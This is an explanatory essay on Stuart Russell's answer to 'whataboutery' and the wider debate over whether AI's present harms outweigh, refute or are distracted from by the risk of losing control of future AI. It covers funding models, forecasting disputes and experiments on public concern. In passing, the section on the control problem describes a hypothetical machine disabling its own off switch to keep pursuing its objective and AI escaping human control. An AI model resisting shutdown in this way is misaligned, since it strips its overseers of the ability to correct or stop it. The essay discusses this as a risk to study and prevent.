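# Present AI harms and future AI risk: Stuart Russell's reply to "whataboutery"

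## What Russell argued, and what "whataboutery" means

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (first edition 1995) with Peter Norvig. His 2019 book for general readers, *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, is about what may happen if machines become more capable than people. Its sixth chapter answers common ways of dismissing worries about this. Russell calls one of them "whataboutery", which means responding to a concern by pointing to a different one.

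AI systems already make biased decisions about loans and jobs, help governments watch their citizens, spread disinformation and take over people's work. These are the near-term or present harms. The long-term or future risk is that AI more capable than people escapes human control. Many people now expect such AI soon, so they object to the term "long-term". A common objection to research on the future risk is that the present harms are the real problem. In his chapter's passage on whataboutery, Russell answers a different objection.

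### The control problem and the two research communities

Russell describes the control problem as that of "retaining absolute power over machines that are more powerful than us". He traces the difficulty to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine picks whatever actions best achieve it. People cannot write down everything they care about, and a capable machine may sacrifice whatever the objective omits. A car told to reach the airport as fast as possible will drive at 180 miles an hour if it takes the order literally. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then starved. Switching the machine off may not help. A machine fails at any objective if it is switched off, so a sufficiently intelligent one has a reason to disable the switch. Neither behavior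 requires malice or consciousness. The worst outcomes count as existential risks, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Researchers who worry about AI fall roughly into two communities. AI ethics deals mainly with the present social effects of AI, especially on fairness, rights and power. AI safety deals mainly with preventing severe failures of advanced AI, though some people use the term for all AI harms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers. They took 1,770 AI ethics papers from the field's two main conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they collected 1,780 papers from an earlier collection and from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. The ethics papers dealt largely with injustice and tangible harm,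 while the safety papers dealt largely with preventing risks from what AI systems may become able to do. Both sets of papers raised concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

The picture is probably a little too neat, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted papers by venue or author and left out blog posts, where much safety research first appears. It is still more accurate than the caricatures they also describe, in which ethics is only about algorithmic fairness and every safety researcher cares only about the far future.

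### Whataboutery and fair comparison

Whataboutery, also known as whataboutism, is responding to a complaint by raising a different problem. Suppose a tenant tells the landlord that the smoke alarm on the stairs is dead, and the landlord answers, "What about the lift?" The lift may be broken, and may even be the more urgent repair, but the alarm is still dead and the landlord has said nothing about it.

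Now suppose the landlord says, "You're right about the alarm. I can pay an electrician for one day this week, and the lift has trapped two people this month, so I want the lift done first." This landlord also brings up the lift, but accepts the tenant's concern, explains that both repairs need the electrician's one day, and gives a reason for doing the lift first. The tenant can dispute that reason by arguing that a fire would be worse than an hour in a lift, but has no grounds for calling the reply a dodge.

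"What about the harms AI does today?" can be either kind of reply, because people use it to make at least three claims:

- **The refutation claim:** present harms show that the future risk is unreal or not worth any work.
- **The priority claim:** limited money, talent or attention should go to present harms first.
- **The distraction claim:** talk of future risk in fact reduces the attention or resources that present harms get.

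Only the refutation claim has the same form as the landlord's first answer. Calling the other claims whataboutery does not answer them, because the priority claim requires a comparison and the distraction claim is about cause and effect, which has to be checked against evidence.

### What chapter 6 covers

In Chapter 6, "The Not-So-Great AI Debate" (pages 145–170), Russell sorts the objections he has heard into denials that the problem exists, deflections, in which people accept that it exists but advise against working on it, and quick fixes.

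The denials vary a lot in quality. Some well-known researchers, whom Russell does not name, have argued that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, makes a more serious objection, that intelligence has many dimensions and "smarter than humans" therefore means nothing. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people but have gained little from it. He answers those who call superhuman AI impossible with the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933. Leo Szilard read the report in *The Times* the next morning, went for a walk and worked out the nuclear chain reaction. Others say that real experts are not worried. Russell points out that one *Popular Science* article making this claim relied on interviews with four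 researchers, all of whom had called the long-term safety of AI an important issue.

Russell groups the deflections under three headings: "You can't control research", "Whataboutery" and "Silence". He answers the first by citing biologists, who have refrained from altering the human germline for decades, with few breaches. Under "Silence", he responds to people who think talking about risk is bad for funding, and to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who trusts an advanced society's culture of safety to deal with the danger. Russell answers that such a culture consists of people pointing out what could go wrong.

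Russell then briefly discusses tribalism. Arguments over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and fossil fuels each split into "pro" and "anti" camps that treated anyone who conceded a point to the other side as a traitor. Russell feared the same would happen with AI. The rest of the chapter considers quick fixes: switching the machine off, sealing it in a box, pairing it with people, merging with it, or giving it no human goals. He sees some merit in boxing a system that only answers questions, but little in the other proposals as solutions to the control problem.

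When Russell introduces the deflections, he lists the view that there are "more important things to focus on than the end of civilization". The present-harms objection fits that description, although the wording is hardly fair to it, since someone who thinks the end of civilization very unlikely can sensibly put other things first. The chapter has no section that answers this view directly, and the section on whataboutery appears where that answer should be.

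### The whataboutery passage

The passage runs from the bottom of page 156 to the end of page 157. Russell begins by saying that he learned the word "whataboutery" from an adviser to a British politician who had to put up with it at public meetings. Whatever the politician's speech was about, someone would ask about the plight of the Palestinians. The example is well chosen because the plight is real and the question can be sincere, yet the question has no bearing on a speech about, say, hospitals.

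Russell then turns to AI, writing that people who mention the risks of advanced AI are likely to be asked, "What about the benefits of AI?" He gives two examples. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, complained that gloomy predictions often overlook AI's potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook said that arguing against AI means arguing against safer cars and better diagnoses. Setting aside the suggestion that anyone who mentions risks is "against AI", Russell reads both men as claiming that talking about risks means ignoring the benefits or even negating them.

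He calls this "precisely backwards" and gives two reasons. If AI promised no benefits, nobody would have a motive to develop it and the danger would never arise. And if people fail to deal with the risks, they will get no benefits. He supports the second with the example of nuclear power. After the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, several European countries gave up nuclear power or announced plans to, and since 1990 the world has commissioned new plants at about a tenth of the earlier rate.

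So the "what about" that Russell answers concerns the benefits of AI. The passage contains nothing about bias, surveillance or lost jobs. Russell published a magazine version of the chapter in October 2019 as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. It has the same two quotations and the same two reasons, but not the word "whataboutery". In it, Russell also jokingly asks whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity".

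The first reason does not carry over to present harms. It depends on people funding the research that creates the danger because they hope for its benefits. Present harms, such as discrimination by hiring software, give no one a reason to build more capable AI.

The second reason also applies in part. A society that made its hiring software fair and then lost control of its machines would not keep the improvement for long. But this argument works only if the risk of losing control is big enough to matter, which the objector doubts. The nuclear example also supports working on present harms. Accidents that had already happened set back the nuclear industry, and the harms AI does now could likewise turn the public against it. That is a reason to work on both problems, but not a reason to put either one first.

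The people on the other side of the argument also differ. Etzioni and Zuckerberg were defending AI against its critics, whereas those who raise present harms are usually critics of AI, so Russell's remarks about a pro-technology tribe do not fit them. But it is still true, as the word "whataboutery" implies, that a second problem, however real, does not make the first one go away.

### "Too soon to worry"

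Russell gives better support for working on control now on pages 150 to 152, where he answers people who say that superhuman AI is too far off to worry about. People who want to deal with today's harms first often assume this too, because putting off work on control is safe only if there will be time to do it later.

Russell first objects that the case for concern never depended on superhuman AI being close. His main reply is that when to start on a problem depends on both when it will arrive and how long a solution will take. If the problem will arrive in year T and the solution takes D years, work must start by year T − D, even if T is far off. Suppose astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, fifty years after the book came out. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could know in advance how long the work would take.

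Neither number is known for AI. Russell grants that the arrival of superhuman AI is harder to predict than the effects of climate change, and adds that it might therefore come sooner than expected. A critic could answer that the asteroid in the story is certain to hit, but the danger from AI is disputed. Russell mentions a closer parallel in passing, which is that NASA already works on ways to deflect asteroids even though it knows of none that poses a significant risk in the next hundred years. NASA also reports that about 74 percent of near-Earth objects larger than 460 feet have not been found.

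The other analogy comes from Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell points out that this comparison also assumes nobody is likely even to try moving billions of people to Mars, whereas the attempt to build superhuman AI is already under way, at huge expense. He suggests comparing it instead to a plan to send the human race to Mars with no thought for what it will breathe, drink or eat on arrival. He adds that, taken literally, even one astronaut would overpopulate Mars, because it can support no one, and that the groups planning to send people there are rightly developing life-support systems.

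This shows that a risk's distance is not by itself a reason to do nothing. It doesn't settle how much to do, and Russell asks for little. He closes with the blogger Scott Alexander's remark that skeptics and believers both want "a couple of bright people" to start on preliminary aspects of the problem. An effort that small would take very little away from work on present harms, but a much larger one would need a further argument.

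### Present harms in the book and since

Russell takes present harms seriously. Chapter 4, "Misuses of AI", spends nearly thirty pages on surveillance, automated blackmail, faked video, autonomous weapons, job losses and biased decisions, and he introduces it as "a call to act before it is too late". Only about two of those pages cover bias. Russell traces it mostly to the data and the culture behind the data, and explains that several reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once. He hopes that awareness of the issue will spread, though a reader from AI ethics might want him to offer more than that. The book also begins its argument about control with a present harm, the effect of social media algorithms on their users.

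In a 2023 interview, CNN asked Russell about the risks of AI, and he replied, "Let me start with the present". He named social media algorithms, software that discriminates when it filters job applications, automated blackmail, and the effects on employment and education. He then turned to machines whose objectives conflict with human interests, which he called "the big question" for many researchers, including himself.

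The following year, Russell helped set up the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose name includes both concerns. A steering committee under him began work on it in May 2024, according to the CDAC Network, one of its affiliates. The association has drawn support from both communities. The Future of Life Institute recommended a grant of $1.85 million (*International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2025), and Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has joined as an affiliate. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference* reports that Russell opened the association's first conference, in Paris in February 2025, by saying that humanity could have safe and ethical AI or no AI at all, but was pursuing "a third option".

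He went into more detail in a question session on January 29, 2026, which Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026) summarizes. The association's policy goals for the year included privacy for conversations with AI, a right to know whether one is talking to a machine, and rules against systems that make children emotionally dependent. They also included limits on autonomous weapons and a ban on AI that copies itself. Russell wanted developers to prove that a system respects such limits before they release it, with a standard that depends on the harm. A system that passes itself off as human once a month might be tolerable, but he suggested a limit of perhaps one chance in 100 million per year for human extinction.

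This is about the closest Russell has come to answering "what about present harms?" He wants to address both present and future harms, and he asks for much stricter proof where the damage would be greater. This is a reasonable answer to the refutation claim, but it leaves open what to do when money or attention is short.

In June 2026 Russell said that humanity was already losing control of AI, according to the German news report *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026). That autumn OpenAI decided not to release a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns about its alignment, meaning whether its goals matched human interests. Russell was not surprised, and he told *The Information* that perfect alignment is unattainable and that he regrets having introduced the term in 2014, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026). He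 explained the difficulty using the King Midas problem, in which a fixed objective works well enough in a laboratory, where a machine can do only a few things, but becomes dangerous once the machine acts in the wider world.

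## Why present harms do not refute a future risk, and when they bear on priorities

### The missing step

Written out in full, the refutation claim is very short:

1. AI systems harm people now.
2. Therefore the risk that future AI escapes human control is unreal, or needs no work.

AI does cause harm today, but it doesn't follow that the future risk is unreal or needs no work without a second premise. Concluding that the risk is unreal requires something like "a technology that does one kind of harm today cannot do a different and worse kind later". Coal is a counterexample. Its smoke harmed Londoners long before anyone worked out what burning coal does to the climate, and the smoke was no evidence about the climate either way. Concluding that the risk needs no work requires the premise that nobody should work on a future problem while a present one remains, a rule that would stop a city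 from building a flood barrier while any of its roads needed repair.

Few critics of AI safety would accept either premise, and they usually have a separate reason for dismissing the risk. Häggström (2024) reports in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, the risk would be just as unreal had AI never harmed anyone. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) likewise claims both that arguments for existential risk lack empirical support and that governments should deal with observable harms first. The observable harms are not evidence for the first claim, which needs its own defense.

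### The same flaw in reverse

The reverse argument, that present harms can wait because extinction would be far worse than anything AI does now, has the same kind of gap. Hospitals set broken wrists even though cancer is worse. How bad an outcome would be doesn't settle how likely it is, or how much good a given amount of work would do.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who used to work at Google, has made a comparison that looks like this argument. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI group, lost her job in late 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. (Google maintains that she resigned.) According to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), when CNN asked Hinton about his silence over her departure, he answered that her ideas "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines taking over. His answer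 comes close to whataboutery, since the question was about how Google had treated a colleague.

The magazine then asked Hinton whether he stood by this. He replied that he considers biased systems a lesser threat than much smarter machines replacing people, "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Hinton is ranking the threats, and he rejects the idea that present harms can wait. Häggström points out that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres quoted the sentence in a 2024 paper without its last 14 words, a cut he calls malicious. Whatever the motive, the omitted words distinguish Hinton's view from the reverse argument.

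Häggström expected to find each community telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls come overwhelmingly from AI ethics, with little from AI safety beyond an occasional snide remark. He acknowledges that his own work is mostly on the safety side, so he may miss slights that ethics researchers notice.

The reverse argument has a serious version, which comes from longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. If trillions of people might one day live, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction seems to outweigh almost anything done for people alive now. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, object that this goes too far, because it implies reducing the risk even if the present generation must make extreme sacrifices. They think governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes,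 but they base this on ordinary cost-benefit analysis. That analysis counts what the present generation gives up, so it can also give weight to present harms.

### The priority claim at its strongest

The argument for giving present harms priority starts from the fact that money, talent and attention are limited. Present harms are certain, and identifiable people suffer them, while experts dispute both the future risk and whether anyone knows how to reduce it. The next dollar therefore probably does more good if it goes to present harms. This conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

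Funding and attention for work on AI are limited. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announces a five-year program by ten foundations, or $100 million a year for everything from the arts to security. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher, objected in 2023 after the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, report his complaint that research funding and attention are limited and that a focus on existential threats implies other harms are of no consequence.

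*Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (Dihal, 2020), a review of *Human Compatible* in *Physics Today*, is a good test of the difference between this claim and whataboutery. Dihal, who led a research project at Cambridge on the stories people tell about AI, found Russell's treatment of current ethical issues "commendable". Her main objection was that too many people write about superintelligence "rather than more pressing issues such as algorithmic injustice". She wished Russell had asked whether superintelligence deserves so much attention when existing AI causes enough problems.

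The rest of Dihal's review shows that her objection is not whataboutery, though it could pass for it when read alone. She agrees that "a few brilliant people" should think about superintelligence, with the stress on "a few", because she considers superintelligence within our children's lifetime a much lower risk than catastrophic global warming or a world war. This is a fair claim about priorities because it accepts the concern about superintelligence and offers a comparison that Russell could dispute.

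Dihal's argument is not strong, though. Her comparison is with global warming and world war, so it doesn't show that algorithmic injustice is more pressing than superintelligence. She also says "too many" without counting who is working on what. Russell's chapter ends by asking for "a couple of bright people", so he and Dihal hardly differ on numbers. Her reason has also become weaker since she gave it. Häggström recalls that in 2020 the most respected forecast put transformative AI at a median of three decades away, and that by mid-2024 many estimates were under ten years.

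### An illustration: dividing 100 units

How far should doubt about the future risk move money toward present harms? A made-up example helps here. Suppose a funder has 100 units to divide, with x going to present harms and y to research on control, so that x + y = 100. Let the total benefit be

a√x + b√y

where a and b stand for how much good each kind of work does. The square roots express diminishing returns. Four times the money does only twice the good, because the funder pays for the best projects first.

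At the best split, moving a unit from one side to the other no longer helps. The last unit spent on present harms adds about a/(2√x), and the last unit spent on control adds about b/(2√y). Setting these equal gives √x/√y = a/b, so x:y = a²:b².

If a and b are equal, the funder should split the money 50/50. Suppose a skeptic persuades the funder that losing control is half as likely as the funder had thought. Control research then prevents half as much expected harm, so b falls by half and the split should become 4:1.

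| Value of b | Present harms | Control research |
|---|---|---|
| equal to a | 50 | 50 |
| half of a | 80 | 20 |
| a tenth of a | 99 | 1 |
| a hundredth of a | 99.99 | 0.01 |

So the skeptic's argument justifies moving 30 units to present harms, but not the remaining 20. With a = 1 and b = ½, the 80/20 split yields a benefit of about 11.2, while spending everything on present harms yields 10.

This result depends on the square roots. With constant returns, the benefit is ax + by, the hundredth unit does as much good as the first, and the whole budget should go to the kind of work with the larger coefficient, however small the difference. Halving b would then turn a tie into a 100/0 split, and the funder would have to choose. Something similar happens when the resource can't be divided, as with a single hire or one slot in a parliament's timetable. People who say "we can do both" are assuming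 diminishing returns, which seems reasonable for whole research fields but not for the front page of a newspaper.

The square-root formula also never puts the best share for control research at zero, but a more realistic model can. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) starts from a one-time 1 percent risk of extinction about ten years from now. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of the risk, values a life at $10 million, roughly as US agencies do, and gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year. It falls to 8.3 percent if the risk is 0.5 percent, and to zero if the risk is 0.1 percent. In about a third of the 10 million simulations Jones ran with varying assumptions, the best level was also zero, because the risk was very low or the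 spending achieved too little.

Jones weighs safety spending against ordinary consumption, so his model doesn't show how to divide a budget between AI ethics and AI safety. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he put optimal safety spending at 1 percent of US GDP or more, which is over $310 billion a year, or about 3,000 times the annual budget of Humanity AI. If his figure is right, the money would have to come from well outside AI ethics, so the two fields may be competing for the wrong funds.

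### Is the risk real?

All these calculations depend heavily on how likely the future risk is. Häggström thinks this is the central disagreement between the two communities. He accepts that there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere if existential risk from AI is imaginary, but thinks efforts to silence AI safety are misguided if it is real. His case that it is real has three parts: people can build machines vastly better than themselves at whatever it takes to gain power, they may do so fairly soon, and such machines may end up with goals that conflict with human welfare unless someone takes care to prevent it. He complains that ethics researchers who dismiss the risk rarely explain which part is wrong.

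Some evidence suggests that he has located the disagreement correctly. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI, then paired optimists with pessimists to find where their reasoning first diverged. On existential risk, about 40 percent of these basic disagreements were about what causes what, 26 percent were about forecasts, and only 11 percent were about values. Most of the guests were not AI ethics researchers, so the result may not apply to the quarrel Häggström describes.

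The same study also suggests that concerns about present harms, like those about future risk, are partly speculative. Nearly half of the basic disagreements over jobs were about forecasts. Some people have certainly lost work to AI already, but much of the case for acting on jobs now rests on predictions of how many more will lose it.

Häggström's question is too coarse in one respect, because a "real" risk could have a probability anywhere from one in a thousand to nine in ten. Jones's simulations show that even a real risk may not be worth spending on if little would reduce it. Doubting the risk also would not automatically justify moving its funding to AI ethics. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that such doubts also strengthen the case for spending on poverty, global health and climate change.

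### Can the probabilities bear the weight?

Some critics reject this kind of calculation, arguing that nobody knows the probability well enough. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only a few ways. Car insurers use records of similar drivers, but there are no past cases similar to extinction by AI. Astronomers can use physics to calculate the risk from asteroids, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while the median estimate among people with a record of accurate forecasting was 0.38 percent. The experts' high-end estimates were at least 100 times the accurate forecasters' low-end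 estimates.

Track records don't help either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that they never give a probability below 1 percent. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that this forecaster was worse than a perfect forecaster.

The objection seriously weakens the illustration above, because a hundredfold uncertainty about b covers the whole table, from the top row to the bottom. Averaging doesn't remove the problem. A funder who gives equal chances to b = a and b = a/100 should treat b as about half of a, which leads back to roughly 80/20. That average comes almost entirely from the higher estimate, which may be only a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else.

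But the objection doesn't show that present harms refute a future risk, because not knowing a probability is different from knowing that it is low. One reader commented under the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides, and that Narayanan and Kapoor were themselves confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. The essay is also narrower than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the use of forecasts in public policy, especially policy that limits people's freedom, but accept that forecasts may help private decision makers. A foundation dividing up its grants could accept most of the essay. For governments, they recommend measures that do good on balance even if the risk is negligible.

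Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests showing how much is unknown. If three faces of a die are visible, one with a star and two blank, the evidence guarantees a star on at least one of the six faces and allows for stars on as many as four. Putting the chance of a star at "one in three" hides that range. Similarly, an expert who gives a 25 percent chance of catastrophe may have strong evidence or almost none. If they have almost none, that seems a reason to fund research that would narrow the range, which would cost much less than 15.8 percent of GDP.

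Present harms and future risks can be compared, at least roughly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 AI risks, from discrimination to machines pursuing their own goals, on one scale. The experts estimated the chance that each would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming that governments and companies took practical precautions, the average estimate was 11 percent for inequality and unemployment and 9 percent for AI with misaligned goals. These estimates are also opinions, and the $100 billion threshold puts a bad recession in the same category as extinction. Still, the experts didn't consistently rate future risks as more serious than present harms, or the reverse.

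### Judging a risk and the politics of risk

Setting priorities this way is hard work, and most people who say that X distracts from Y have probably not done it. Hardly anyone complains that cancer research distracts from road safety, although both need public money. People tend to make this complaint when they distrust those working on X. If critics admit that AI might cause extinction, they raise the standing of those who have warned about it, people they may oppose on almost everything else. Distrust can't be the whole explanation, since someone who is sure the danger is imaginary can sincerely call it a distraction, as a doctor might say of healing crystals. But the complaint then depends on showing that the danger is imaginary.

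Sætra and Danaher distinguish evaluating a particular risk from the politics of risk, meaning the effects of talking about it and the motives of those who do. To evaluate risks, they recommend charting likelihood against impact, as companies already do. They tentatively rate runaway AI as low likelihood and very high impact, and bias as extremely high likelihood and lower impact. The response should then be proportionate to the risk, and tolerating a risk for now is acceptable. They say a chemical company can clean up spills this year while also planning for the day its whole business model fails.

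They doubt that this will satisfy everyone. Emily Bender, a linguist who studies language technology, has said that people worried about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms. Some critics think that choosing which risks go on the chart is already a political act, and they have a point, because whoever chooses the risks decides whose problems get measured.

A political objection to a warning about AI doesn't establish whether the warning is correct. Joanna Bryson, who works on AI policy, called the 2023 extinction statement regulatory interference and suggested that its real aim was to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI Act. If she is right, lawmakers should be wary of what the signatories propose, but advanced AI would be no safer. Critics who press this objection need evidence of how such warnings affect laws, budgets and news coverage, which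 arguments about superintelligence can't provide.

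## Whether concern about future AI draws attention from present harms

The distraction claim, that talk of future risk takes attention or resources from present harms, doesn't depend on whether the risk is real, so someone who believes in the risk can still make the claim. The claim spread in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI. In May, Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction.

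### The critics' case

In June 2023, *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It compared warnings about future AI to "a magician's sleight of hand". The philosopher Price (2024) quotes this phrase with disapproval in *Big bang, low bar*.

Gebru, Bender and two colleagues had already objected to the pause letter, which cited their research. They agreed with some of its recommendations but complained of hype that "steers the discourse" towards imagined digital minds, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google's ethics team, put it more personally in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." (Melanie Mitchell of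 the Santa Fe Institute, a different researcher, made a similar complaint to *El País* in 2024.)

In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, Whittaker argues that stories about thinking machines distract people from the power of the handful of corporations that decide what the technology does and whom it serves. She also objects to Hinton's remark that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own, because present harms can threaten the existence of the people who suffer them. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, likewise says the existential risk she worries about is AI systems harming people. She makes the most specific version of the distraction claim, that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts resources and lawmakers' attention.

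Price replies to *Nature* that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day, so about three serious accidents a year would be roughly one per 10 million flights. Price thinks a technology that could kill everyone should be at least that safe. This is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't answer Buolamwini, because even a correct warning can take up a hearing that would otherwise have dealt with hiring software.

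### Who gains from talk of extinction

Many critics add that the distraction benefits AI companies. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Alex Hanna, a colleague of Gebru's, argue that company laboratories use "pseudoscientific research reports" to direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. They call the voluntary commitments that AI executives made to President Biden in 2023 "toothless". In the AI Now Institute's *AI Isn’t Omnipotent. It’s Janky*, the institute's director, Amba Kak, says that regulation today is what really scares the companies.

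In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) explain how concern about future AI could draw attention from present harms. They write for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates harm done by automated systems. They argue that a company loses nothing in the near term by warning about superintelligence. If AI stays under control, the profits continue, and if it doesn't, everyone dies and profits no longer matter. Meanwhile, the company can fund safety research and look responsible without answering for the harm its products do now.

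The argument that concern about extinction suits AI companies holds for vague warnings about distant machines. It is much weaker for demands that would cost the companies money immediately, such as a pause in development or the proof of safety before release that Russell wants.

Loi and colleagues also give some evidence of influence. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), has directed $336 million to AI safety research. A fellowship it funds placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later helped lead the Senate's forums on AI policy. This shows that people worried about future AI have money and access. Showing that they draw attention from present harms would also require knowing where the money would otherwise have gone, or what the senators would have discussed instead.

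### Four alleged effects

The fullest examination of the claim is by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They reconstruct it from press articles and blog posts as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, where they argue for regulating themselves.
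3. It lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
4. It leads politicians to write laws for hypothetical future systems.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does now. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention away from present harms.

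They accept that investment has soared, with funding for generative AI growing nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion. But they think the release of ChatGPT explains this better than worry about future AI does, since the release caused both the investment and much of the worry. Some of the new money could also fund work on present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and civil society groups signed the extinction statement, as well as executives. Executives have long been prominent in policy debates, and those in tobacco and energy used that prominence to play risks down. Swoboda and colleagues concede that lobbying for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but they blame the profit motive for this.

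Their reply on framing is the weakest. They mention that Google took its Gemini image generator offline in February 2024, after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, and that its chief executive called the results "unacceptable". This shows that a company will respond to a scandal about its own product, but it doesn't show what the company's lobbyists talk about. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to risks. A company could do that while its executives speak freely about the far future. Swoboda and colleagues make a better point, that frightening the public is a risky way to avoid regulation.

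On legislation, they cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. The example only partly supports their argument, because the legislature had passed the vetoed bill and so had used some of its limited time on catastrophic risk.

Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because the supply of attention and resources isn't always fixed. They accept that there are some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias and toxic language from training data may reduce present harms but do nothing to prevent extinction, so someone with a single budget has to choose. They fairly conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", but they don't show that it is false.

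One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and published the pause letter. His affiliation doesn't make the arguments wrong, but it is a reason to be careful with the examples, because other examples, such as the pause letter itself, might have made the critics look better.

### Three experiments on public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether concern about future AI draws attention from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

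Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about immediate problems, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The items came from real news stories, rewritten by ChatGPT in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

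The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If such headlines distracted the public from immediate harms, they should also have lowered ratings of those harms. The table shows what happened to those ratings. The adjusted p-value is roughly the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests Hoes and Gilardi ran. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

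| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Five of the six changes are increases, but only one of those is statistically solid. The sixth is a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. The drop narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment was larger and didn't reproduce it, so it may well be due to chance, but the paper's title is still more confident than these numbers justify. Hoes and Gilardi report the results more carefully, writing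 that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, but their discussion section is as confident as the title.

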